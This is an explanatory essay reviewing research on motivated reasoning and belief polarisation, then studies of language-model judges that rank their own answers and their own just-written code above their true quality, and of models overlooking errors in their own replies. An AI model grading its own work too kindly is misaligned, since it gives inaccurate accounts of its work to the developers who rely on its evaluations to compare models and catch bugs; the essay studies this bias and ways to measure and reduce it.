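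Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and found polarisation when they asked people how their own views had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent. Biased assimilation is therefore well established, but the claim that balanced evidence usually drives people apart is not.

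### What happens after a correction

Evidence can also keep influencing people after they learn that it was false, an effect called belief perseverance. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10, then revealed that they had assigned these scores at random. The students given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than the students given low scores rated theirs.

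One explanation is that a student who hears that she did well on a test looks for a reason, and remembers that friends often confide in her. When the researchers withdraw the score, she still has the memory. The memory is real, but she doesn't allow for the different ones she would have found if her score had been low. Psychologists find something similar with news. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes the "continued-influence effect", in which a claim affects people's memory, inferences and decisions even after an explicit retraction.

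Perseverance means that a correction doesn't fully work. The backfire effect is the stronger claim that a correction makes people more convinced of a falsehood. It became famous through a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who gave students mock news articles in which a politician made a doubtful claim, some with a correction and some without. In two of five experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among those already inclined to hold it.

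Other researchers have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of the experiment on different issues, and Guess and Coppock report that only one showed a backfire. Some psychologists had worried that repeating a myth to correct it would make it more familiar and so more believable, but *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* notes that this effect has also failed to replicate. Some of the original findings may have come from measurement error. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* cites a 2020 review noting that most studies reporting a backfire had measured belief with a single question.

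Nyhan himself now thinks backfire effects are extremely rare. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he argues that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but that the improvement fades and most people never see the correction. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. Only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election also read the fact-check. Politicians and media outlets that people trust may also keep repeating the false claim.

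If Nyhan is right, many of these people are more like the diner who never goes back to the restaurant than the man who hears contempt in every greeting. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of health misinformation, mentions two reviews that found no risk of backfire. But it also mentions research that gives fact-checkers a different reason to be careful, because fact-checks and advice about misinformation made people more suspicious of true information too.

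### Does skill with numbers make people more biased?

People who reason well should be better at finding their own mistakes, but they may also be better at finding excuses. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) used a deliberately tricky table to test which effect was stronger. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the kind of problem they used.

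| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In a set of invented data, crime rose less often in cities with gun control (75%) than in cities without it (84%). At a glance, the raw counts make gun control look harmful, because crime rose in 223 cities that had it and only 107 that didn't, but the data included more cities with gun control.

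Kahan and colleagues gave problems like this to 1,111 American adults. For some, the table was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and for others it was about a cream for skin rashes. Swapping the column headings reversed the right answer. 59% of people gave the wrong answer. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, whichever answer was right. On the gun problem, they did much better than less numerate people only when the right answer suited their politics.

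As a result, the most numerate people were the most divided. Among numerate people, those whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate people stopped at the easy answer if they liked it and did the calculation only if they didn't. This is the third habit of the violinist's father. Each person's reasoning may look fine to her because she checked the answer that seemed wrong.

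However, the estimate was imprecise, with a margin of error of 16 points on the 20-point difference between the two gaps. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found that people's politics affected their answers but did not find that numerate people were more biased. Kahan and a colleague replied to early failures to find this effect by saying that a proper test needed a large, representative sample of Americans.

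Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested 2,355 people on five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a data table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But more numerate people did better by about the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the topic of the original study, the political gap was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people, whereas Kahan and colleagues had found a larger gap among the more numerate.

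Two recent experiments suggest that the bias depends on how hard the data are to read. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, showed people an invented study of whether Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism in German towns. People again did better when the right answer fitted their ideology. In an experiment with 974 British residents, explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly. In a second experiment, adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Gustafsson and colleagues also reviewed earlier replications and concluded that numeracy helps people find the right answer but may not affect their bias.

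Partisan bias doesn't appear in every study. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But the wider evidence for partisan bias is strong. A 2018 meta-analysis, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Bias Is Blind*, found it across political topics and types of study, and *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, a 2024 review by Ditto, Celniker and colleagues, calls favouritism towards one's own side robust. The evidence doesn't support the further claim that skilled reasoners are usually the most biased.

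### The case that people are being reasonable

People who have good reasons for a belief should expect studies that contradict it to be flawed more often than studies that support it. In the same way, if a thermometer reads 45°C for a child who looks healthy, her mother should doubt the thermometer. People who doubt contrary evidence are therefore not necessarily believing what they want to believe.

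Suppose Helen is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime. She thinks half of all studies are sound, that a sound study finds the right answer 90% of the time, and that a flawed one does so half the time. If she learns only that a study found deterrence, she should think there is a 60% chance that it was sound, compared with 34% if it found no deterrence. Someone who shares her assumptions about studies but is 80% confident that the death penalty doesn't deter crime should reverse those two figures. So biased assimilation, the tendency to rate evidence more favorably when it supports what you already believe, is not by itself a sign of irrationality.

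Helen should still become less confident when a study contradicts her. A study that finds no deterrence should lower her credence from 80% to 63%, and a second that finds deterrence should bring it back to 80%. These updates alone don't explain how she could reasonably end up above 80% after mixed evidence. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed three explanations.

Thomas Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that scrutiny produces evidence of its own, which can help a belief survive contrary evidence. Suppose Helen and her opponent read the same two studies, one supporting each side. If Helen examines the unwelcome study closely and finds a real flaw, she knows something that a careless reader doesn't, and she should give the study less weight. Meanwhile, her opponent finds real flaws in the other study. Each then responds reasonably to the evidence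 they have, which is no longer the same. Looking harder at a surprising result isn't foolish either, since nobody has time to check everything.

This defence is weaker if Helen knows how she has been searching. Say that she has read ten studies on each side, checked only the ten she disliked for flaws, and found serious ones in five. If she counts the studies that remain, she has ten for her view and five against it. But if the two sets are of similar quality, she should expect about half of the studies she didn't check to have serious flaws too, which would leave about five on each side.

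A second answer is that the meaning of evidence can depend on a person's other beliefs. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), by Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, develops this idea. In a hypothetical case, a ministry denies a rumour about a secret weapon. Rita and Omar agree that an honest ministry would deny 80% of false rumours and 20% of true ones, and that a devious ministry would do the reverse because it ignores harmless rumours. But Rita is 90% sure that the ministry is honest, and Omar is 90% sure that it is devious. If Rita starts with a credence of 40% in the rumour and Omar with 60%, and both follow Bayes' theorem exactly, the denial widens their disagreement by lowering her credence to 19% and raising his to 81%.

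In *Rational Polarization* (2023), Kevin Dorst discusses searches that find nothing. Suppose Helen thinks there is a 50% chance that a study has a flaw, and that she would notice a flaw 60% of the time. If she looks and finds none, her credence that the study is flawed should fall to 29%. Over many such studies, her average credence would stay at 50%, so she could not expect scrutinising only the other side's work to shift her views.

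But Dorst points out that a fruitless search is ambiguous. Helen can't be sure whether there was nothing to find or she missed something obvious, so she can reasonably be unsure how far to lower her credence. If she lowers it only to 40%, her average credence after many searches will be 58%. In Dorst's model, she can expect each search to make her beliefs more accurate, yet a long series of searches aimed at one side's evidence moves her predictably towards the other side.

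Guess and Coppock, who found no backlash in their own experiments, agree that people can move away from the evidence and still be reasoning in a Bayesian way. But people who reason this way can still be wrong. If the ministry is honest, Omar has become more confident of a rumour that is probably false, and each further denial will strengthen his belief even though he has no wish to believe it.

### Separating wishes from expectations

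Critics in the 1970s argued that people's earlier beliefs alone could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. The two explanations are hard to separate because people usually want their existing beliefs to be true. The best test is a case in which someone hopes their belief is wrong. For example, a patient may be nearly certain that she has a serious illness but desperately hope that she doesn't. She will question a test that says she is healthy if her expectations guide her scrutiny, or one that says she is ill if her hopes guide it.

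Another approach is to randomly assign people a wish. Kunda describes a 1976 experiment in which people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They liked that person better than the other two. Unless they thought the researchers had matched them, learning whom they would date gave them no evidence about that person's character. The experiments on introversion are less clear, because a good student who learns that introverts do well academically has some reason to think she is an introvert, whether or not she would like to be one.

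In politics, researchers have mostly tried to separate the effects of political identity and prior beliefs statistically. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's prior beliefs about each policy, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. This suggests that political identity has an effect of its own, but surveys measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the remaining 8.1 points may come from beliefs the survey missed.

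*Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) notes that decades of research have not settled the debate. A promising method is to have people judge a study's methods before they learn its result. The title of Celniker's (2022) dissertation gives the outcome: *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*. But a reasonable person may also change her rating when she learns the result, so the size of the change matters. In Helen's case, lowering her credence that the study was sound from 50% to 34% would be reasonable, but lowering it to 10% would not.

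### An oracle that survives its mistakes

Some beliefs last because of the other beliefs around them, even if nobody is reasoning badly or wishfully. The best-known example is in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s. To settle an important question, Azande asked it while giving poison to a chicken, and took the bird's death or survival as the answer. They then tested a second bird with the meanings reversed, so if the first had died, the second had to live to confirm the answer. If each bird had an even chance of dying whatever the question, half of these double tests would still give a clear verdict.

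Suppose a man asks the oracle whether his family will stay healthy if he builds a new home by the river. The oracle says yes, and the test on the second bird confirms it. He builds the house, and within a month his son is gravely ill. Evans-Pritchard recorded various explanations that Azande gave for such failures.

| Explanation | What the man already believes |
|---|---|
| The person who gave the poison had broken a taboo | Certain foods and sexual contact spoil the oracle |
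| A witch interfered | Witches harm people and can disturb an oracle |
| Someone gathered the wrong plant | Only one kind of creeper gives good poison |
| The poison was too old | Poison loses its power over time |
| The ghosts were angry | The dead can affect the living |

Each explanation uses a belief that he held before his son fell ill and that he thinks other events have confirmed. He can even ask the oracle, with fresh poison, whether a witch spoiled the first answer. If the answer is yes, he can take the failure as more evidence of witchcraft, which the oracle has helped to expose. Evans-Pritchard wrote that Azande "reason excellently in the idiom of their beliefs".

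The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the case in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) to give three reasons why such belief systems are stable. The first is circularity, because people defend each belief with the others and meet objections one at a time. The second is that the system holds further explanations in reserve, so a failure that can't be blamed on stale poison can still be blamed on witches or ghosts. The third is that evidence for a rival idea never builds up. To suspect that the poison works by chance, the man would need to have seen many unexplained failures, but he explains each one away before the next occurs.

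Because he takes the failures one at a time, he misses how much they should lower his confidence together. Suppose he is 95% confident in the oracle and thinks that, because of witches and stale poison, even a good oracle is wrong one time in ten. A worthless one would be wrong half the time. One wrong answer should lower his confidence to 79%, a second in a row to 43% and a third to 13%. He could keep his confidence by deciding that interference is so common that even a good oracle is wrong half the time, but then he would have no more reason to trust its next answer than a coin toss.

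Polanyi thought that scientists' beliefs are stable in much the same way, and that scientists are often right to set contrary observations aside. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune within one degree of the position Urbain Le Verrier had calculated. When Mercury also strayed, Le Verrier proposed another planet, but nobody could find it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Each proposal predicted where a planet should be, so astronomers could test it by looking there. The man by the river could also test whether his poison was too old, but his only way to check for a witch is to ask an oracle.

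Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman, in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011), distinguish excuses that believers add from defences built into the belief. If a psychic fails a test and blames a headache, she has added an excuse. But if her theory has always held that psychic powers fade when sceptics are present, she would expect to fail in front of them. Similarly, a conspiracy theory that includes a cover-up predicts that investigators will find nothing.

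A theory can consistently predict a lack of evidence, but a believer can't consistently count every outcome in its favour. If leaked documents would make him more confident of a conspiracy, finding none has to make him at least slightly less confident. Boudry and Braeckman suggest that nobody needs to design these defences against contrary evidence. People give up beliefs that are easy to refute, so the strange beliefs that last tend to have a reply to every objection.

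Many of the Azande oracle's answers also went untested. People often asked it who was bewitching them, and no later event could contradict the answer. If it warned a man that a journey would kill him, he stayed at home and, like the manager who never hired from the college, didn't find out what would have happened. Evans-Pritchard used the oracle to run his household while he lived among the Azande, and said he found it as satisfactory as any other method he knew.

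## Do language models judge their own work too kindly?

Developers often have language models grade other language models' answers, or their own, because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. A model used this way is called an LLM (large language model) judge. Its prompt contains a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and it replies with a score, a ranking or a choice between two answers. Researchers can also measure the probability the model gives each possible choice, such as 70% for answer A and 30% for answer B. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, spent $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human graders would have cost at least $5,000.

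Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. It matters because developers use judges' verdicts to compare models and choose training data. It is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may actually be better. If a model gets 90 of 100 exam questions right and its rival gets 60, a fair judge will usually prefer the first model's answers, even if the judge is that model. Subtracting the scores a judge gives to others from the scores it gives to itself therefore mixes bias with quality, as Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface*. They add verdicts from outside judges as a stand-in for each answer's actual quality.

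Two papers propose different explanations for self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, fine-tuned models and found that the better a model could recognise its own text, the more it favoured that text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler cause, low perplexity. A text has low perplexity for a model if the model can easily predict each next word. Compared with human graders, LLM judges gave higher ratings to low-perplexity text, whether or not they had written it. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so it could favour that writing without recognising it.

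### The same answer before different judges

Researchers can separate bias from quality by keeping an answer fixed and changing the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford, used this method with eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions submitted by practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst without seeing which model had written each one. Including several further tests, the study covers 13,760 judgments.

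The bias for each answer is the average rank the other seven judges gave it minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias is +2. Writing well doesn't raise a model's bias, because both ranks are for the same answer.

| Judge | Average place of its answers, all judges | Rivals' answers it ranked below its own | Places higher than other judges put its answers | Extra points it gave its answers, out of 5 |
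|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

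All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The other columns show that a cruder measure could easily mislead. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself above its rivals, but the other judges usually ranked it first too. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked itself below its rivals, but still higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, but still ranked them more than two places higher, which can happen if a judge scores every answer strictly.

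The result did not depend on the grading criteria, since judges given none still showed an average bias of 1.26 places. The bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so a judge that disagrees with the other seven might be right, but this can't explain the results for all eight models together. If every model had placed its own answers correctly, those placements would have averaged 4.5, the midpoint of a ranking of eight. The table implies that they averaged about 3.4, so the models placed their own answers about one place too high on average, whatever order the doctors would choose. This assumes that each question has one correct order. If some doctors would reasonably prefer a thorough answer and others a short one, each model may simply be judging by the same standard it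 followed when writing.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Questions with checkable answers avoid that difficulty, because a judge that picks its own wrong answer over a right one has clearly made a mistake. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measured how often this happens. In one of its tests, the averages for 11 judges ranged from 40% to 68%. These figures are less damning than they look, because a judge choosing at random would pick its own wrong answer 50% of the time.

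Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for another model's wrong answers to the same questions. For each question x, they calculated

Δs = s(x, own, right) − s(x, other, right)

where s(x, a, b) is the probability that the judge votes for answer a over answer b. "Own" is the judge's wrong answer, "other" is a different model's wrong answer, and "right" is a correct answer from a third model. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answer with probability 45%, and for the other model's wrong answer with probability 40%. It would probably have made most of those mistakes whoever had written the wrong answer, and only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference. On open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly right, other models decided which answer was worse.

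The headline figures are confusing. According to the abstract, 51% of examples in earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if most of the bias survived. But the introduction attributes the 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, and the conclusion puts the remaining bias at only 10.4%.

The detailed results support the introduction. They cover 54 combinations of a judge and a set of tasks. In 28 of these (52%), the judge voted for its own wrong answers significantly more often than for other models' wrong answers. The 51% is therefore a share of combinations, not of individual examples. The 89.6% is the average percentage reduction in measured self-preference after the subtraction, across the 50 combinations that did not involve news summaries.

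Self-preference remains large in some cases, so the average reduction doesn't show that it is only a tenth as serious as people thought. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. In the average, this large bias counts as a 64% reduction. Some judges voted for their own wrong answers less often than for others', which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and raises the average. The remaining bias was significant in 28 of the 54 combinations tested, while chance alone would explain only about three. Across those 28, it averaged about 10 percentage points and ranged from 1 to 23.

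Panickssery and colleagues had used news summaries, but the evidence that models favor their own work on that task did not hold up. When their own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still chose it about half the time, but they chose other models' worse summaries roughly 20 percentage points more often. These comparisons used between 59 and 173 examples each and relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse.

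A judge may favor its own wrong answer because it believes that answer is correct. A pupil who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 will mark 54 as correct and 58 as wrong, whoever wrote them. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only those answers from other models that contained the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar, though less precise. So agreement about the final answer doesn't seem to explain the remaining bias, but the judge might still have found its own explanation more convincing or its own wording more familiar.

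### Recognition, guesswork or shared standards

A judge could therefore vote for its own answers because it recognises them, because it can't tell which answer is better and guesses, or because it grades by the same standards and habits that produced them. Guessing inflates any measure that counts every vote for an inferior answer as bias, even though it favours no author.

Some of this guesswork is systematic. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) gave judges each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. In 55% of cases, the judge picked a different winner the second time. Random choice would produce 50%, so many votes must have depended on the position of the answer. The researchers averaged the two verdicts to cancel out this effect.

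Yang and colleagues also swapped the order of the answers. They checked whether each of 20 judge models could tell a very good answer from a much worse one, then used pairs of about equal quality. They measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders in 74% of pairs, against 43% for other models' answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% and 42%.

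The nine models that judged themselves harshly are hard to reconcile with the Stanford results, in which all eight models favoured themselves. The two studies tested different models on different questions and used different standards of quality. Yang and colleagues relied on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which answers were equally good. If those two models overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, its accurate judgments of its own work would look harsh. Human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs in about 80% of difficult cases, so the standard is reasonable but leaves room for such errors.

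The best way to test for shared standards without self-recognition is to have a model judge answers from other models in its family. Awuni and colleagues did this with four families and never let a model judge its own answers. They compared the support each family's answers received from the judge in that family with the support they received from the other judges. Each family's answers received more support from its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Without this comparison, the Yi judge would have looked neutral, because it gave Yi answers 49.7% support, but the other judges gave those answers only 42.1%.

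Familiar wording may explain much of this effect. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word or part of a word in an answer from their own model family as judges from another family did. The family effect shrank by 61% when the researchers adjusted for how predictable the answers were, but did not shrink when they adjusted for human graders' opinions. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not change the wording to see whether the votes changed.

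The Stanford study contains similar evidence. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes models ranking their own answers. If every judge counts equally, we can estimate from their figures that models ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher than judges from other families did, and answers from the other model in their family about 1.2 places higher. Most of the apparent self-preference therefore extended to a different model from the same company.

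*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when 12 models judged captions for photographs. All of them favoured their own captions, even after the researchers adjusted for each judge's severity and each caption writer's quality, and models in some families also favoured each other. The researchers suspect that reused components and overlapping training data are responsible.

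If familiar wording matters, self-preference should shrink when models judge work that they didn't word themselves. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to choose the 20 most useful ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated each other's choices without knowing who had made them. The choices still reflected each model's taste, and a simple program identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

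Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. But after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge rated, the average self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale, excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same one or two scores. With those two included, it was 0.18 points in the main analysis, though there was no significant effect in a version that let the bias differ between judges. This suggests that similar taste in content isn't enough to produce self-preference, and that wording or style matters more. However, choosing parts of a story is very different from answering a medical question, and an average near zero can result from judges with opposite biases that cancel out.

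Direct evidence that models recognise their own writing is mixed. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and they were right only about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews other studies. In one, models asked to find their own answer picked the one they considered best, while in another, some models did clearly better than chance.

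Models may also react differently to their own text without being able to identify it. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models were more certain about what should come next after text they had written than after text by other models. This was true even when every model had written like a pirate, so the reaction doesn't depend on a model's usual way of speaking. But this finding doesn't show that the reaction affects the grades a model gives.

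To isolate self-recognition, researchers would need to give a judge a wrong answer it wrote and one it didn't, where both contain the same mistake and are equally easy for it to predict. Roytburg and colleagues matched the mistakes but not the predictability, and Awuni and colleagues measured predictability but left out the judge's own answers. Until someone runs the full test, shared writing habits are the better-supported explanation for much of the bias. They would also explain why adding a judge from the same family does little to make a panel fairer.

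### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Maya judged her own argument more strictly when she thought a stranger had written it. Researchers can test a language model in the same way by mislabeling who wrote a text. Panickssery and colleagues reported in an online summary of their paper that swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's preferences on one set of news summaries.

Chae and colleagues tested labels more thoroughly. They paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, one its own and one by another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of another language model. Ratings were 0.43 points out of seven higher with the "own" label than with the other label, and the effect was the same whether the label was true or false. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled work, six of the ten judges both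 raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for work labelled as someone else's.

When the same judges rated research proposals on a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1.

In the Stanford study, by contrast, showing the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. One possible reason for the difference is that a name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" affects a model only if the model takes that name to be its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to favour the name of whichever model they took themselves to be, and that a prompt could change which model that was. Each model's reputation may also have influenced the judges, and they may have relied less on names when they could compare eight answers side by side.

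When running an evaluation, it is sensible to remove labels such as "your previous answer", because the label alone can change a score. But hiding model names does little to prevent self-preference, because the Stanford judges favoured themselves by more than one place in the ranking even when they saw no names.

### Judging code that the model has just written

A label may matter less than the conversation in which the model judges the work. Programmers often ask a model to write code and then, in the same conversation, ask whether it is correct. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared ratings made this way with ratings of the same kind of code in a fresh context, where the model sees the code as supplied by a user. They ran software tests to find out which code worked.

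They measured the quality of the ratings with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen piece of code that passed the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen piece that failed, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always rates passing code higher has an AUROC of 1.

When the model rated code in a fresh context, its ratings distinguished passing from failing code with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its code in the next turn of the conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Given one passing and one failing piece of code, the model ranked them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh context, and 8% to 11% of the time when it had just written the code. The AUROC fell mainly because ratings rose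 more for failing code than for passing code.

The layout of the conversation can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers inserted another model's code into the conversation as if the judge had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written some insecure code usually changed its ratings by less than half a point out of ten. The problem arose mainly when the model really had written the code it was rating, so a developer who tests a judge only on code from other sources would miss it.

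Moving the code to a fresh context is an easy way to avoid this error. It would not have helped the Stanford judges, which wrote and ranked the answers in separate prompts and still favoured their own.

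## Does further reasoning correct a language model's mistake or strengthen it?

A model that overrates the code it has just written might still find the bug if it kept working. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models notice errors in their own replies by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui begins the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. A model that corrects the error in the user's message knows enough to correct it in its own reply.

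The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one and 1,313 school maths problems in which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into a worked solution. It also has 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui measured the gap between the two versions as

gap = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the gap averaged 64.5%. The gap is a relative shortfall, so it would be 65% for a model that reached the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error was the user's and in 28 of 100 when the error was in its own reply.

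| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths | 62% | 20% | 50% |

*Average share of cases in which the models reached the right answer.*

The gap doesn't show that the models approved of the planted errors. After "The answer is 3", a reply looks finished, so a model may stop there, whereas a user's message always calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote an error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. When Khullar and colleagues planted another model's code in a judge's own turn, the judge still rated it accurately, but it had been asked for a rating. Many of Tsui's models may never have looked for the error. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing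 work in a fresh session for a related reason, though it doesn't measure the gap directly.

Tsui also tested errors that the models had made themselves. A model had left each of these errors in its finished answer, so its accuracy in its own reply was 0% by construction, and the formula would give a gap of 100% if it caught even one of them elsewhere. The gap is therefore uninformative here, but when the same text appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and test. Some of those successes may be luck, since retrying only the questions a model got wrong should produce a few right answers by chance. With rates this low even when the errors seemed to be the user's, the larger problem for real mistakes may be that the model can't recognise them at all.

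### Why "Wait" helps

Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less. A reply can't sensibly end on any of these words, and in ordinary writing they often come before a second thought. Because every answer in the benchmark was wrong, these results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

Tsui traces the gap to the examples that developers use to train models to follow instructions. In five common collections, 95% of examples contained at most one correction word such as "Wait" or "Hmm". The typical example contained 30 such words in one collection of text written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from the first of these, which cut the model's gap by 76%. Its accuracy on school maths when errors were planted in its own replies rose from 2% to 36%.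 Over 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, so the model had probably learned a habit of checking rather than new mathematics.

Tsui also compared the model's internal activity in the two versions of the test. Shifting that activity towards the pattern seen when the error is the user's raised accuracy on the same problems from 2% to 31%, without any change to the text. Adding "Wait" barely moves the activity in that direction, so it must work largely through a different mechanism.

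Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state. A number ρ describes whether the disturbance grows as the model writes (ρ above 1) or fades (ρ below 1). They say that a model overlooks its own errors exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word with strength κ, between 0 and 1, restores correction exactly when

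κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The theory is inconsistent as written. Its proof derives the opposite of the stated inequality, so that κ must be smaller than the threshold. Also, whenever ρ is at least 1, the threshold is zero or negative (−0.2 when ρ is 1.5, for example). Any word with any effect would then pass, so the theory can't explain why "Wait" works better than "However". If we use the proof's inequality instead, no word could work.

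### Recovery in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers. In Tsui's tests, these models had small or even negative gaps. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, reached the right answer after 57% of errors planted in its reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 90%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 91% without the added "Wait". Tsui's newest scores are for models from 2025, and most closed models don't let outsiders write the start of a reply, so the benchmark provides little direct evidence about the best models of late 2026.

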